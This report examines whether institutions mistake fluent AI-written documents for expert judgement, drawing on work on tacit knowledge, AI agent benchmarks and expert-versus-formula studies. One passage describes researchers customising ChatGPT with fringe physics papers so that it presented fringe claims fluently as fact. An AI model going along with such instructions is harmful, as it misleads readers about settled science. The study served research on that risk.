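# Fluent text and expert judgement: do institutions mistake one for the other?

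## The claim and its terms

Professionals in medicine, law, research and consulting deliver much of their work as text. Radiologists write reports, barristers write opinions, and peer reviewers write assessments of papers. Hospitals, clients, courts and journals use these documents to judge both the work and the person who did it. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone has been able to get documents of the same kind from a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. Some researchers worry that institutions will mistake the documents for expertise. Whether institutions do so is a factual question, but it is hard to answer without distinguishing terms like "expertise" and "fluency".

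### Two identical memos

In an invented case, a furniture company with two warehouses asks a consultant whether to close the northern one. She spends three weeks reading the lease, going through two years of delivery records and talking to the dispatch manager, with whom she spends a day. He tells her that the northern site also handles returns, which the accounts don't show. She checks that the southern site could take the returns, then writes a two-page memo recommending closure. Meanwhile, someone who has never seen the company types four lines into a chatbot, giving the size of the business, the two sites, their running costs and the question. The chatbot also produces a two-page memo recommending closure. Suppose, improbably, that the two memos match word for word, including the sentence "The southern site can absorb all current functions."

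A reader can check either copy for whether the arithmetic adds up, whether the recommendation follows from the stated facts, and whether anything contradicts what the reader already knows. Since the words are the same, the two memos are equally true and their recommendation to close is equally right. But the reader cannot tell from the page how the sentence about the southern site came to be there. The consultant would have written something else if that site had been full, whereas the chatbot had no information on the point and would have produced the same sentence either way. The reader also cannot tell what the writer considered and dropped, or who will respond when the returns start to pile up.

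This report distinguishes four terms. Text is fluent if it is grammatical, well organised, confident and in the right professional register, whether or not it is correct. Both memos are fluent. Expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialist field well, which here includes finding out about the returns. The expression of expertise is the product that shows this ability, usually a document or a spoken explanation. Reliability is the tendency to be right, or to do the job properly, across the range of cases that actually come up. A single memo can be right or wrong, but reliability is a property of its source, such as a consultant, a firm or an AI system, and one memo is a very small sample of that source's work.

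Knowing which memo came from a machine would help less than one might think, and readers are bad at telling anyway. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of whether people can distinguish AI output from human work. On the kinds of text that evaluators use to judge an author's competence, such as application statements and academic manuscripts, accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Evaluators often thought the AI versions were better. There are exceptions, such as a study of physical therapy applications in which raters were right 97% and 99% of the time, but it had only two raters.

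"AI wrote it" no longer implies that nobody looked into the case. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes 480 tasks that investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers devised for AI agents, which are models that can open files, use software and work through a job in many steps. In January 2026 the best agent passed 22.7% of the consulting tasks at the first attempt. Later in the year Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* put the leading agent's mean score at 84.7%. A mean score is a more lenient measure than an outright pass, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, an agent that scores this well is doing a good part of the investigating as well as the writing. If it had the lease and the delivery records, the invented contrast between the memos would narrow, though the agent would still need some way to hear from the dispatch manager.

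One good result does not show that a model would do the same next time. In September 2026, Mercor (2026) reported that the most consistent model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all four of four attempts at 56.3% of professional tasks. On some tasks, a model searched for the missing information and untangled a set of messy messages in one run, but did not look for the information at all in another. A client who saw only the good run would have no way of knowing that the model had skipped the search in another.

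### How language models produce text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that followed, and adjust its internal weights to reduce the error. Pre-training does not check whether a sentence is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes later stages that change what the model can do. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples. They reward outputs that people prefer, which can favour polish. They also reward answers that pass a check, as in mathematics or programming, which pushes the model towards being right where a check exists. A decision about closing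 a warehouse has no answer key to check against. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and connect them to files, web browsers and other tools.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The distinction is based on evidence from neuroscience. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems, and the brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond to arithmetic. Language models of the time also showed a gap between the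 two competences. GPT-3 wrote grammatical, coherent English but did badly at three-digit addition. Mahowald and colleagues warned against the fallacy that whoever is good at language must be good at thought, whether the judgement is about a person or a machine.

This description of AI is now out of date. Models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems perform at or above expert level on many standardised tests but still fail at some basic tasks. Mahowald and colleagues had allowed for such progress, expecting that a model could in principle acquire much functional competence from language alone. A follow-up, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), examined whether the two competences rely on separate mechanisms inside the models,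 as they do in the brain. A hospital or a law firm can leave that question open. It needs to know that the quality of a text's prose and the quality of its reasoning are separate pieces of information, even when one system supplies both.

### The fluency mechanism

Capraro (2026) stated the worry about institutions most explicitly, in the May 2026 paper *LLMorphism*. He coined that word for the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model. People have long treated fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind. Now that machines produce it, Capraro argues, some people may reason in reverse that if language models can speak like humans, perhaps humans think like language models. One of the possible consequences he traces, which he calls the fluency mechanism, concerns experts. Much expertise becomes visible to others through lectures, diagnoses, legal arguments and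 policy briefs. If AI approximates these, "institutions may mistake expertise itself for sophisticated text production". That would leave out what he thinks makes expert judgement reliable: tacit knowledge (what a person uses without having put it into words), interpretation of the situation at hand, the handling of uncertainty, the norms of a discipline and accountability within a practice. He connects the belief with epistemia, the condition in which plausible wording replaces checking whether a claim is justified.

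Capraro presents these consequences as hypotheses. He acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has, and that some of the risks may prove negligible. Nobody has built a scale to measure the belief. He also can't confidently predict whether it will grow or weaken, since heavy use of language models might strengthen it while technical understanding of them might weaken it. He proposes experiments that would vary people's exposure to the models and then measure how they describe human thought.

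Capraro's argument about the limits of present-day models is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the formal and functional distinction as it stood in 2024, before agents could do much consulting work. But the fluency mechanism does not depend on that argument, since a hospital could misunderstand what its radiologists do even if AI wrote flawless reports.

Capraro gives the mechanism a single paragraph and leaves much of the reasoning implicit. Filled in with help from other writers, the argument has five steps:

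1. Institutions see expertise mainly through text.
2. Polished text used to be evidence of the processes behind it.
3. AI supplies the text without those processes.
4. Institutions do not adjust.
5. So institutions misjudge work and people.

Most writers take for granted the claim about the past, that polish used to be evidence. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that articulate professional prose took education and editorial labour, so it was an imperfect signal of competence, whereas with AI it takes almost no effort. An essay on student writing, *Fluency is not evidence of quality*, makes the more modest claim that a student who wrote clearly had usually thought clearly. Neither text measures how often this was true. Some people always wrote beautifully about things they had not looked into, and Ramos points out that applicants who could pay for professional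 editing had an advantage long before chatbots.

The third step is ambiguous. It could mean that AI supplies the text without the processes a human expert goes through, or without any process that does the same job. Both are true of a memo generated from a four-line prompt. Only the first is true of a memo written by an agent that has read the delivery records, and that alone does not make the memo worse. *Fluency is not evidence of quality* takes this point to its conclusion. Teaching people to spot invented references and gaps in logic assumes that AI output will continue to have them, and that assumption weakens with every new model. If the output becomes as good as an expert's on every measure, an institution that accepts it is not mistaken about the document, though it may still be mistaken about the person who submitted it.

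The conclusion depends most on the remaining claim, that institutions do not adjust. *Beyond "Made with AI"* calls it the "Fluency Trap" when readers go on trusting fluent text as though it were still hard to produce. This describes individual readers, whereas a firm can also interview the consultant, ask for the delivery records, write penalties into the contract or hire someone else to check. A single reader's weakness for good prose shows why such procedures might be necessary, but not that they are missing or that they fail.

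### Three different mistakes

"Misjudging work and people" covers errors that call for different evidence and have different remedies. The simplest is accepting a bad document, as when the furniture company reads a fluent memo, closes the warehouse and discovers the returns afterwards. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research that AI agents largely carry out, calls the academic version "polished mediocrity". A hasty study with thin results now reads as confidently as a real contribution, so reviewers lose the hints about effort that a rough draft used to give. In the experiment in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, participants who saw no special warning signs gave fluent falsehoods an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = .43), so the test does not show that people prefer the falsehoods. It also does not establish that they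 cannot tell the difference, because the test could have missed a real one. Accepting bad documents should become rarer as AI output improves.

An institution can also credit a person with competence that the document does not show they have. The memo may be excellent, but the company makes this mistake if it hires the man who typed the four lines to run the closure because of it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that readers make inferences of this kind. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs of political opinion and then edited AI-written versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. With AI help, the same writers seemed more confident, by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the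 odds of readers placing them in a higher education bracket rose about fivefold. Writers whose own paragraphs had made them seem unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. The AI text therefore erased some of the differences that readers would want to use in judging the writers. The raters were members of the public who had only a paragraph on politics to judge and nothing at stake, whereas a hiring panel has references and an interview. Better models will not prevent this error and may well make it worse.

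The last mistake is to treat a profession as nothing but text production. On a close reading, this is what Capraro fears. An institution can make this mistake even when no document is bad and no applicant is overrated. Alongside the fluency mechanism, Capraro describes a replaceability mechanism, in which organisations that already evaluate people by their reports, code and metrics come to see them as generators of output. Automation then seems justified in principle as well as cheap. In the warehouse case, the company would conclude that it had been buying memos all along and could now get them for almost nothing.

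Consulting is a reasonable test case because its critics have long said that it sells slides. Neely (2026), in *Consulting firms were never really selling slides*, discusses an essay by Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor that divides the value of consulting into analysis, judgement, coordination, credibility and accountability. They say AI is already very good at analysis, but a divisional head who stands to lose a budget still has to accept the recommendation, and a board still needs enough confidence to sign. Armstrong (2026), in *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?*, likewise calls getting a company to carry out the changes a "contact sport" for humans. Spending on strategy consulting grew by 2.3% in 2025 and is forecast to grow by 4% in 2026, although clients who thought they were paying for text should be leaving. Neely, writing from the client's side, thinks most executives already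 know where the value lay. The growth is consistent with that opinion, but equally consistent with clients believing they paid for text and not having cancelled yet.

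## Tacit knowledge: what experts know without writing it down

Capraro puts tacit knowledge first among the things that make expert judgement reliable. Institutions that judge experts by their documents are likely to overlook this knowledge because the documents don't contain it. Sometimes the expert has simply had no occasion to write it down. The dispatch manager in the warehouse case, for example, knew about the returns but only mentioned them when asked a good question. In other cases, asking would not help because the expert could not put the answer into words.

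### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) attacked the idea that to act intelligently is to think of the right facts or rules first and then act on them. He imagines a clever chess player teaching a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent might memorise them all, recite them on demand and still play badly, because he can't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

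Ryle's main argument is that acting intelligently cannot always require considering a suitable rule first, because that requirement leads to a regress. Considering rules is also something people do well or badly, and a weak chess player may think of the wrong one. To choose well, he would first have to consider a rule about which rules to consider, and before that another, without end, so nobody could ever start to act intelligently. Since people do act intelligently, they must at some point simply be able to apply what they know, and that ability is not another fact they know. Ryle thought that written rules come afterwards, when someone studies people who already have the skill, as Mrs Beeton's recipes describe what good cooks were already doing.

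Philosophers still dispute how much the regress argument proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the usual reply that the regress starts only if using knowledge is always a deliberate act. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about the fact that turning it opens the door, so know-how might still be knowledge of facts. A difficulty for this view is that someone can watch a swimmer, learn that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Some defenders answer that knowing how to swim requires grasping that fact in a practical way, which includes being able to swim that way. An institution reading a report doesn't need to settle the dispute, since both sides accept that a person may be able to state all the relevant facts and still lack the skill.

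The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", which became the subject's slogan. He had already explained this at length in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he argues that people attend to one thing by relying on their awareness of many others. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on countless small movements that she could not list. A witness recognises a face at a glance, but the British police of the time needed a file of 550 facial features to build a likeness from the witness's description, and the likeness was still only one clue among others. Diagnosis works the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi calls this knowledge useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

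Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge can become explicit. A study can later identify some of a cyclist's movements, and a coach may find the results useful. Polanyi's point was that the cyclist could ride before anyone had done the study.

### Secrets, bodies and groups

Polanyi's examples mix several reasons why knowledge goes unsaid. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational wave physicists since 1972, separates them. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls knowledge "relational" if it is tacit for no deep reason, for example because people are keeping a secret or because an expert doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear.

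Collins's standard example is the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser that many laboratories tried to copy in its early days. As Collins and Thorne (2026) retell it in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put the heavy capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice and mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept one lead short enough to avoid too much inductance, a resistance to rapid changes in current. The diagrams showed the connection but not its length. Many of the builders who got the length right did not know why it mattered. The explanation became common knowledge and was written down only later.

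Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins gives the example of cycling in traffic, which also requires a sense of how people on the road behave. He believes that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge. He is more pessimistic about collective knowledge, though he qualifies this with "as far as we can foresee" and allows that some genius may yet explain it.

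Most skilled work mixes all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins says a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The people who bake, sell and eat the bread set that standard.

### The paper that ten physicists ignored

Towards the end of 2010 a physicist sent Collins a paper arguing that the detectors at LIGO, the American gravitational wave observatory, could never work. The detectors send light through a vacuum, and he argued that the effect they are meant to detect would appear only if the light travelled through a material. If he was right, a billion-dollar international programme had been doomed from the start. He worked in the physics department of an established university and had published the paper in a physics journal. Collins, who gives him the pseudonym "John Clapham", emailed the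 paper to a dozen gravitational wave physicists and asked what they would do with it. The study appeared in 2014 as Collins's *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, and an earlier working paper, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, gives the questionnaire and the replies.

Ten physicists answered, most of them senior. One working physicist in the field called the paper "professionally done" and said its author knew how to write a scientific paper, which in this report's terms means it was fluent. None of the ten planned to study it further, and only two would ask anyone else's opinion. They had not refuted it, either. Only one, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds, and the calculations he cited, which he had made years before, rested on premises that Clapham was challenging. Another physicist described a folder of about 800 papers, many of them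 good, that he had downloaded but not found time to read.

Collins drew on the replies and his own knowledge of the field to list eight grounds for ignoring the paper, and Collins and Thorne reprint that list. They think a citation index might formalise the seventh ground and regard the others as tacit. That seems too strict, because someone could write at least a crude rule for most of them, as the middle column suggests.

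| Ground for ignoring the paper | A rule someone could write | What the rule would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training directs attention elsewhere | None; a reading list records only the result | When to look outside the list |
| 2. Tacit aspects of style | None | What makes an abstract seem to protest too much |
| 3. Never heard of the journal | Check whether people in the field cite it | How obscure is too obscure |
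| 4. Never heard of the author | Search a publication database | Whom a specialist ought to have heard of |
| 5. Never met this article or a similar one by the author | Search for earlier papers and for replies to them | Whether silence means rejection or novelty |
| 6. Little record of accomplishment | Count papers in approved journals | Which journals to approve |
| 7. The same few people write, edit and cite | Calculate the share of self-citations | Where to set the limit |
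| 8. Attacks on relativity are past their sell-by date | Flag papers on listed topics | Who adds a topic, and when to remove it |

The last column draws on the physicists' knowledge. Collins had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he couldn't conclude anything from that because he didn't know what a physicist would normally have heard of. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags". The self-citation test is also unreliable, since Collins's own paper cites its author about as often as Clapham's does.

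Someone has written down a rule for the eighth ground. *Automating the Horae*, a 2016 paper on the physics preprint server arXiv, reports that arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, admitted that the system immediately flags articles on topics long out of date. Clapham's record shows how useful such a mark can be. He had more than 50 papers on arXiv, and the latest 40, going back to May 2002, were all in "general physics", the section where moderators put work they think less of. A clerk who knew what that label meant would have had a strong hint within a minute, but only because people who knew physics had already judged the work.

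Rules like these would also shut out good ideas that look odd. Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves with cheap equipment were wrong, but the whole detection programme grew out of them. Physicists later gave two more of his unorthodox ideas a proper hearing because of his reputation, but then ignored a paper he published in 1996. One of Collins's respondents mentioned, unprompted, the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

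Ten emails are a small sample. Collins argues that a field with a common language does not need a large one, and the answers were uniform, but one of the eight grounds is his own inference. The physicists put most of their grounds into words quite easily but did not explain how to apply them, like Ryle's chess player handing over his maxims. LIGO has since detected gravitational waves, so the physicists were right, but one case is little evidence of how accurate such judgements usually are.

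Collins worried about what happens when people without this knowledge read the same literature. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, explained to parliament why the state would not distribute the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, and urged members to consult the "huge volume of literature" on the internet about its dangers. Mainstream researchers had virtually no disagreement about the short treatment in question, but to an outsider that literature looked like a live scientific controversy. Mbeki may have had political reasons that he did not state. Even so, his government, without any AI, cited papers that specialists had stopped taking seriously, which is close to the mistake this report examines.

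### Learning what nobody has stated

Tacit knowledge used to look like a barrier to automation, because a programmer can't write down a rule that nobody can state. The economist David Autor called this "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), and described how machine learning can get round it. Engineers give a system many examples of a task done well and let it find the regularities, which nobody has to state. If medical students can learn diagnosis from cases that a teacher has corrected, a machine may be able to learn from cases too.

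In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant. It suggested replies during live chats, which staff could use or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, with attention to what the best performers did. Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the economists could compare staff who already had it with staff who did not yet, 5,179 people in all. Those with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as staff with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Weaker workers also began to write more like stronger ones. The economists took this as suggestive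 evidence that the assistant had picked up what good workers do and spread it to others.

This is good evidence that machines can learn what nobody has told them. Whether it counts against Collins depends on the kind of knowledge. The assistant presented what it had learned as sentences on a screen, so the best workers could have written it down, but nobody had got them to. Much of it was therefore what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. The company also had an enormous number of chats that showed whether the customer's problem was solved. Few consultancies or research groups have comparable records of how their own decisions turned out.

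In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state causes all the behaviour that fits the rule. Budding could be right about language models and Collins right about physicists, because Davies's definition concerns a system's internal workings, while Collins's concerns membership of a group.

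In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce the published numbers in thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*, starting from public data. Eleven of the papers left open at least one choice that the agents needed to make. The researchers looked more closely at a fourteenth paper, which reported that a population of old stars spreads about 2.7 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Milky Way. It was unclear which stars to include, whether to leave out part of the sky, and whether to correct a small known error in the satellite's distance measurements. Combining these choices gave twelve possible analyses. All twelve ran without trouble, but their answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published figure.

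The paper included the correction for the satellite's error. The agents read the number but didn't see that the later calculation depended on it until the twelve results made the effect obvious. Wang and colleagues suppose that an experienced astronomer might have made the connection intuitively, but they didn't test astronomers on the same task. Their preprint still has blanks where the models' names should be, so readers can't tell whether the agents were current. The result from the eleven *Nature* papers is firmer, because the gaps in a text don't depend on who reads it.

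### Would access to the conversation be enough?

Collins and Thorne answer the machine learning objection by arguing that models learn from the wrong material. They say new scientific knowledge begins in conversations among small groups of specialists who know and trust one another, including emails between people who have met. Some of it is published later. A model trained on the written record learns what a field has settled but misses the conversations in which specialists decide what deserves attention. Collins and Thorne write that this is partly because specialists don't include models in those conversations.

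On settled questions, the written record may be enough. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) accept that models mostly agree with mainstream science, since the mainstream supplies most of the technical text on the internet. They uploaded ten fringe papers on each of two topics to a customised version of ChatGPT and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists marked answers about one of the topics, the fine-structure constant. They gave the ordinary version's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10 and the customised version's answers zero or close to it, although the latter were fluent and detailed. This shows how easily someone can make a model present fringe science as fact, but not that a model would fail to recognise the fringe papers if asked, because the researchers had told it not to compare them with mainstream work.

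Companies now record meetings and keep years of messages, and they could give all of it to an AI agent. Collins and Thorne concede that models might learn much more this way, but they have two reservations. One is that expert groups control who takes part, whereas a model given everybody's conversations would learn from cranks as well as physicists. That is a problem for a developer collecting speech from the public, but it hardly applies to a law firm that gives an agent its own meetings, because the firm has already decided who attends them.

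Their other reservation is harder to answer. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational wave physicists and learned to discuss their work well enough to pass for one of them in blind tests, yet he could not use most of the eight grounds himself. He and Thorne attribute this to his lack of a general apprenticeship in physics before he joined the specialists. If decades of conversation were not enough for him, recordings may not be enough for a model. But a model is trained on far more physics text than Collins has read, which might make up for part of the apprenticeship. Collins and Thorne hope to study what spoken material would add, but have no results yet.

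One company has begun trying to capture an individual professional's unstated methods. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe a system that first only observes a professional at work, then drafts under supervision, and gains independence one skill at a time as the professional corrects it less often. In a small pilot, the average quality score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after the system turned a professional's material into an explicit account of method and style. However, another AI model gave the scores, and Weber and Taneja ran no significance tests. They acknowledge the underlying difficulty that many different methods would fit any set of observations. They also note that recording a coaching session or a consultation with a patient requires a lawful basis and respect for the rights of the people recorded.

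Recordings would probably recover a lot of relational knowledge, including the warehouse returns if anyone ever mentioned them in a meeting. They would recover less where nobody says the important thing aloud. A transcript from a TEA laser laboratory might never mention the capacitor's position, though a camera would show it. A recording of other people being corrected is also a poor substitute for being corrected oneself. An agent that does real work in a group and gets comments on its drafts is closer to an apprentice, and some firms could set that up with what they already have.

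### First drafts as practice

Ryle, Polanyi and Collins give similar accounts of how people acquire this knowledge. Ryle says a teacher can tell a pupil facts, but the pupil learns a skill by doing exercises, receiving criticism and imitating examples, until they can judge their own performance. Polanyi's medical student practises under a teacher's guidance and keeps improving over years of cases. Collins's physicist picks up the field's reading habits while earning a doctorate.

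In professions that work through documents, trainees get much of this practice by writing first drafts. A trainee solicitor drafts a contract, a partner sends it back covered in corrections, and the next one is better. If AI writes the draft, the partner corrects the AI's work and the trainee may learn little. Ravindran, in *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, argues that firms are using up the early-career experience from which judgement develops. He added oral examinations to take-home assignments and found that many students who had handed in graduate-level work struggled to answer basic questions about their reasoning. He worries most about beginners who use AI on matters of judgement, because they don't know enough to notice what is missing. *On the Dangers of Large-Language Model Mediated Learning for Human Capital* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that learners will get synthetic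 accounts of the world instead of first-hand experience.

Neither work measures the effect, and Ravindran's classroom had no comparison group. The argument also assumes that a trainee who doesn't write the first draft does nothing else that teaches her. She might spend the time finding faults in the AI's version, or write her own and ask the AI to criticise it. Ryle counted good examples among the things that help a pupil learn, and AI can provide any number of them.

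The customer-support study offers some hopeful evidence that staff learn from using an assistant. When the assistant broke down, staff who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. Ravindran objects that call-centre work is largely routine and factual. The staff also stayed in the conversation throughout, reading each suggestion and deciding whether to send it, so they were more involved than a trainee who forwards a finished memo.

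Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin came closer to the case of the first draft in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered a single session and tested what the engineers understood about one library. Becoming a good lawyer or physician takes years, and a quiz would not measure most of what Collins's physicists knew.

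## When professional judgement is reliable

People who worry about lost apprenticeships assume that the judgement trainees would have gained is worth having. Capraro assumes the same when he lists tacit knowledge as part of what makes experts reliable. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1950s, mostly by comparing experienced professionals' judgements with the results of simple formulas, and the formulas have often been more accurate.

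### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of making predictions about people, which he and Grove later defined in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a professional considers the case, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In the mechanical or statistical method, someone puts the facts into a fixed procedure, such as an equation, and accepts the result. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success and violence, and most of the professionals were clinical psychologists. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information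 the professionals had.

In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, brought together 136 comparisons of formulas with professional judgement, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies (46%), the two methods did about equally well in 65 (48%), and the professionals were clearly more accurate in only 8 (6%). Other ways of analysing the data reduce the 46% to a third. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Some of their largest advantages were in predicting university results, job turnover and suicide attempts, and in diagnosing throat infections.

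The formulas' average advantage of 10% is modest, and in nearly half the studies the professionals did about as well. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, so paying for professional judgement is harder to justify even when the two are equally accurate. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes hand over their caseload to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to use.

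An experiment by Lewis Goldberg, published in 1970, suggests why experts lose. Kahneman and Klein describe how he gave 29 clinicians the results of a personality test with 11 scales and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The patients, 861 in all, already had independent diagnoses. For each clinician, Goldberg then worked out the weights that best reproduced that person's judgements, which gave a formula of the type

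w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

where each x is the patient's score on one scale and each w is the importance that the clinician seemed to give it. On new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas had no knowledge of psychosis beyond what Goldberg had extracted from the clinicians' own answers. Their advantage was that they applied it in the same way every time, whereas people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. If the clinicians were also using some subtler, unstated knowledge, it did not make up for their inconsistency. They had only test scores to work with, though, and might have noticed more if they had met the patients.

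### Two experts, one case

Inconsistency also appears when different professionals judge the same case. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Its best-known measurement comes from a large insurance company, where 48 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, each priced the same set of realistic cases. Kahneman describes the policies as expensive but routine, such as insurance for financial firms against fraud (Conversations with Tyler, *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, 2018). To compare two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two.

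Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, repeats an example from the book in which one underwriter sets an annual premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55% of their $13,100 average, which was also the median difference among the company's underwriters. At least one of the two missed the right premium by $3,600 or more, whatever it was. The median for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, was 43%. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), in strategy+business, reports that when Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much variation they would expect, the median answer was 10%.

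Kahneman went too far when he concluded in the interview that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk. Two underwriters can disagree by half about every price and still agree about which of two banks is riskier, and the 55% figure doesn't rule this out. Disagreement also means different things in different professions. In a study of American judges summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years. Some of that gap may come from different views about what punishment is for, which is unfair to defendants but isn't a failure to predict anything.

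Nobody at the insurance company had known about the variation between underwriters' quotes, because a customer normally gets only one quote and either quote would look like professional work if read alone. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a financial services firm that discovered its own variation by accident, when a longtime customer sent the same application to two of its offices, got very different quotes, and went to a competitor.

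### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein began their joint paper expecting to disagree. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still found the next candidate just as easy to read. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out to see whether it will work, and then act. They seemed to do this very well.

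Kahneman and Klein also measured experts against different standards. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and compare them with less experienced people, while researchers in Kahneman's compare experts with the best available formula. A psychologist could easily be respected by colleagues and still do worse than the formula. The evidence for fire commanders' judgement is therefore weaker than the evidence against clinicians' judgement, because colleagues can be wrong about who is good.

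Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition comes from recognising patterns, and that people can learn to recognise a pattern only under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between what an expert can notice and what happens next, and the expert must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those links. Misleading feedback is worse than none, as the case of an early 20th-century physician shows. He often correctly predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself, because he checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands.

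Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could detect babies developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the signs they had been using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. Kahneman and Klein don't say how often the nurses raised false alarms, so their account shows that the nurses had real knowledge but not how accurate they were.

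The two conditions help to explain a pattern that another psychologist, Shanteau (1992), had already noticed in *Competence in experts*. He argued that researchers disagreed about how good experts were because they had studied different fields. Those who admired experts had mostly looked at subjects such as physics, where the material stays the same, while the sceptics had mostly looked at people who predict human behaviour. The table applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions to four occupations from Shanteau's comparison.

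| Occupation | Is the environment regular? | Is the feedback good? | Performance in Shanteau's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess master | Yes, the rules never change | Yes, every game has a result | Good |
| Stockbroker | Hardly, because prices already reflect public information | Quick, but luck swamps skill | Poor |
| College admissions officer | Somewhat, since formulas can predict students' results | Slow, and absent for rejected applicants | Poor |
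| Auditor | Yes for unpaid invoices, less so for signs of fraud | Good for invoices, but an undetected fraud may never come to light | Good at some tasks, poor at others |

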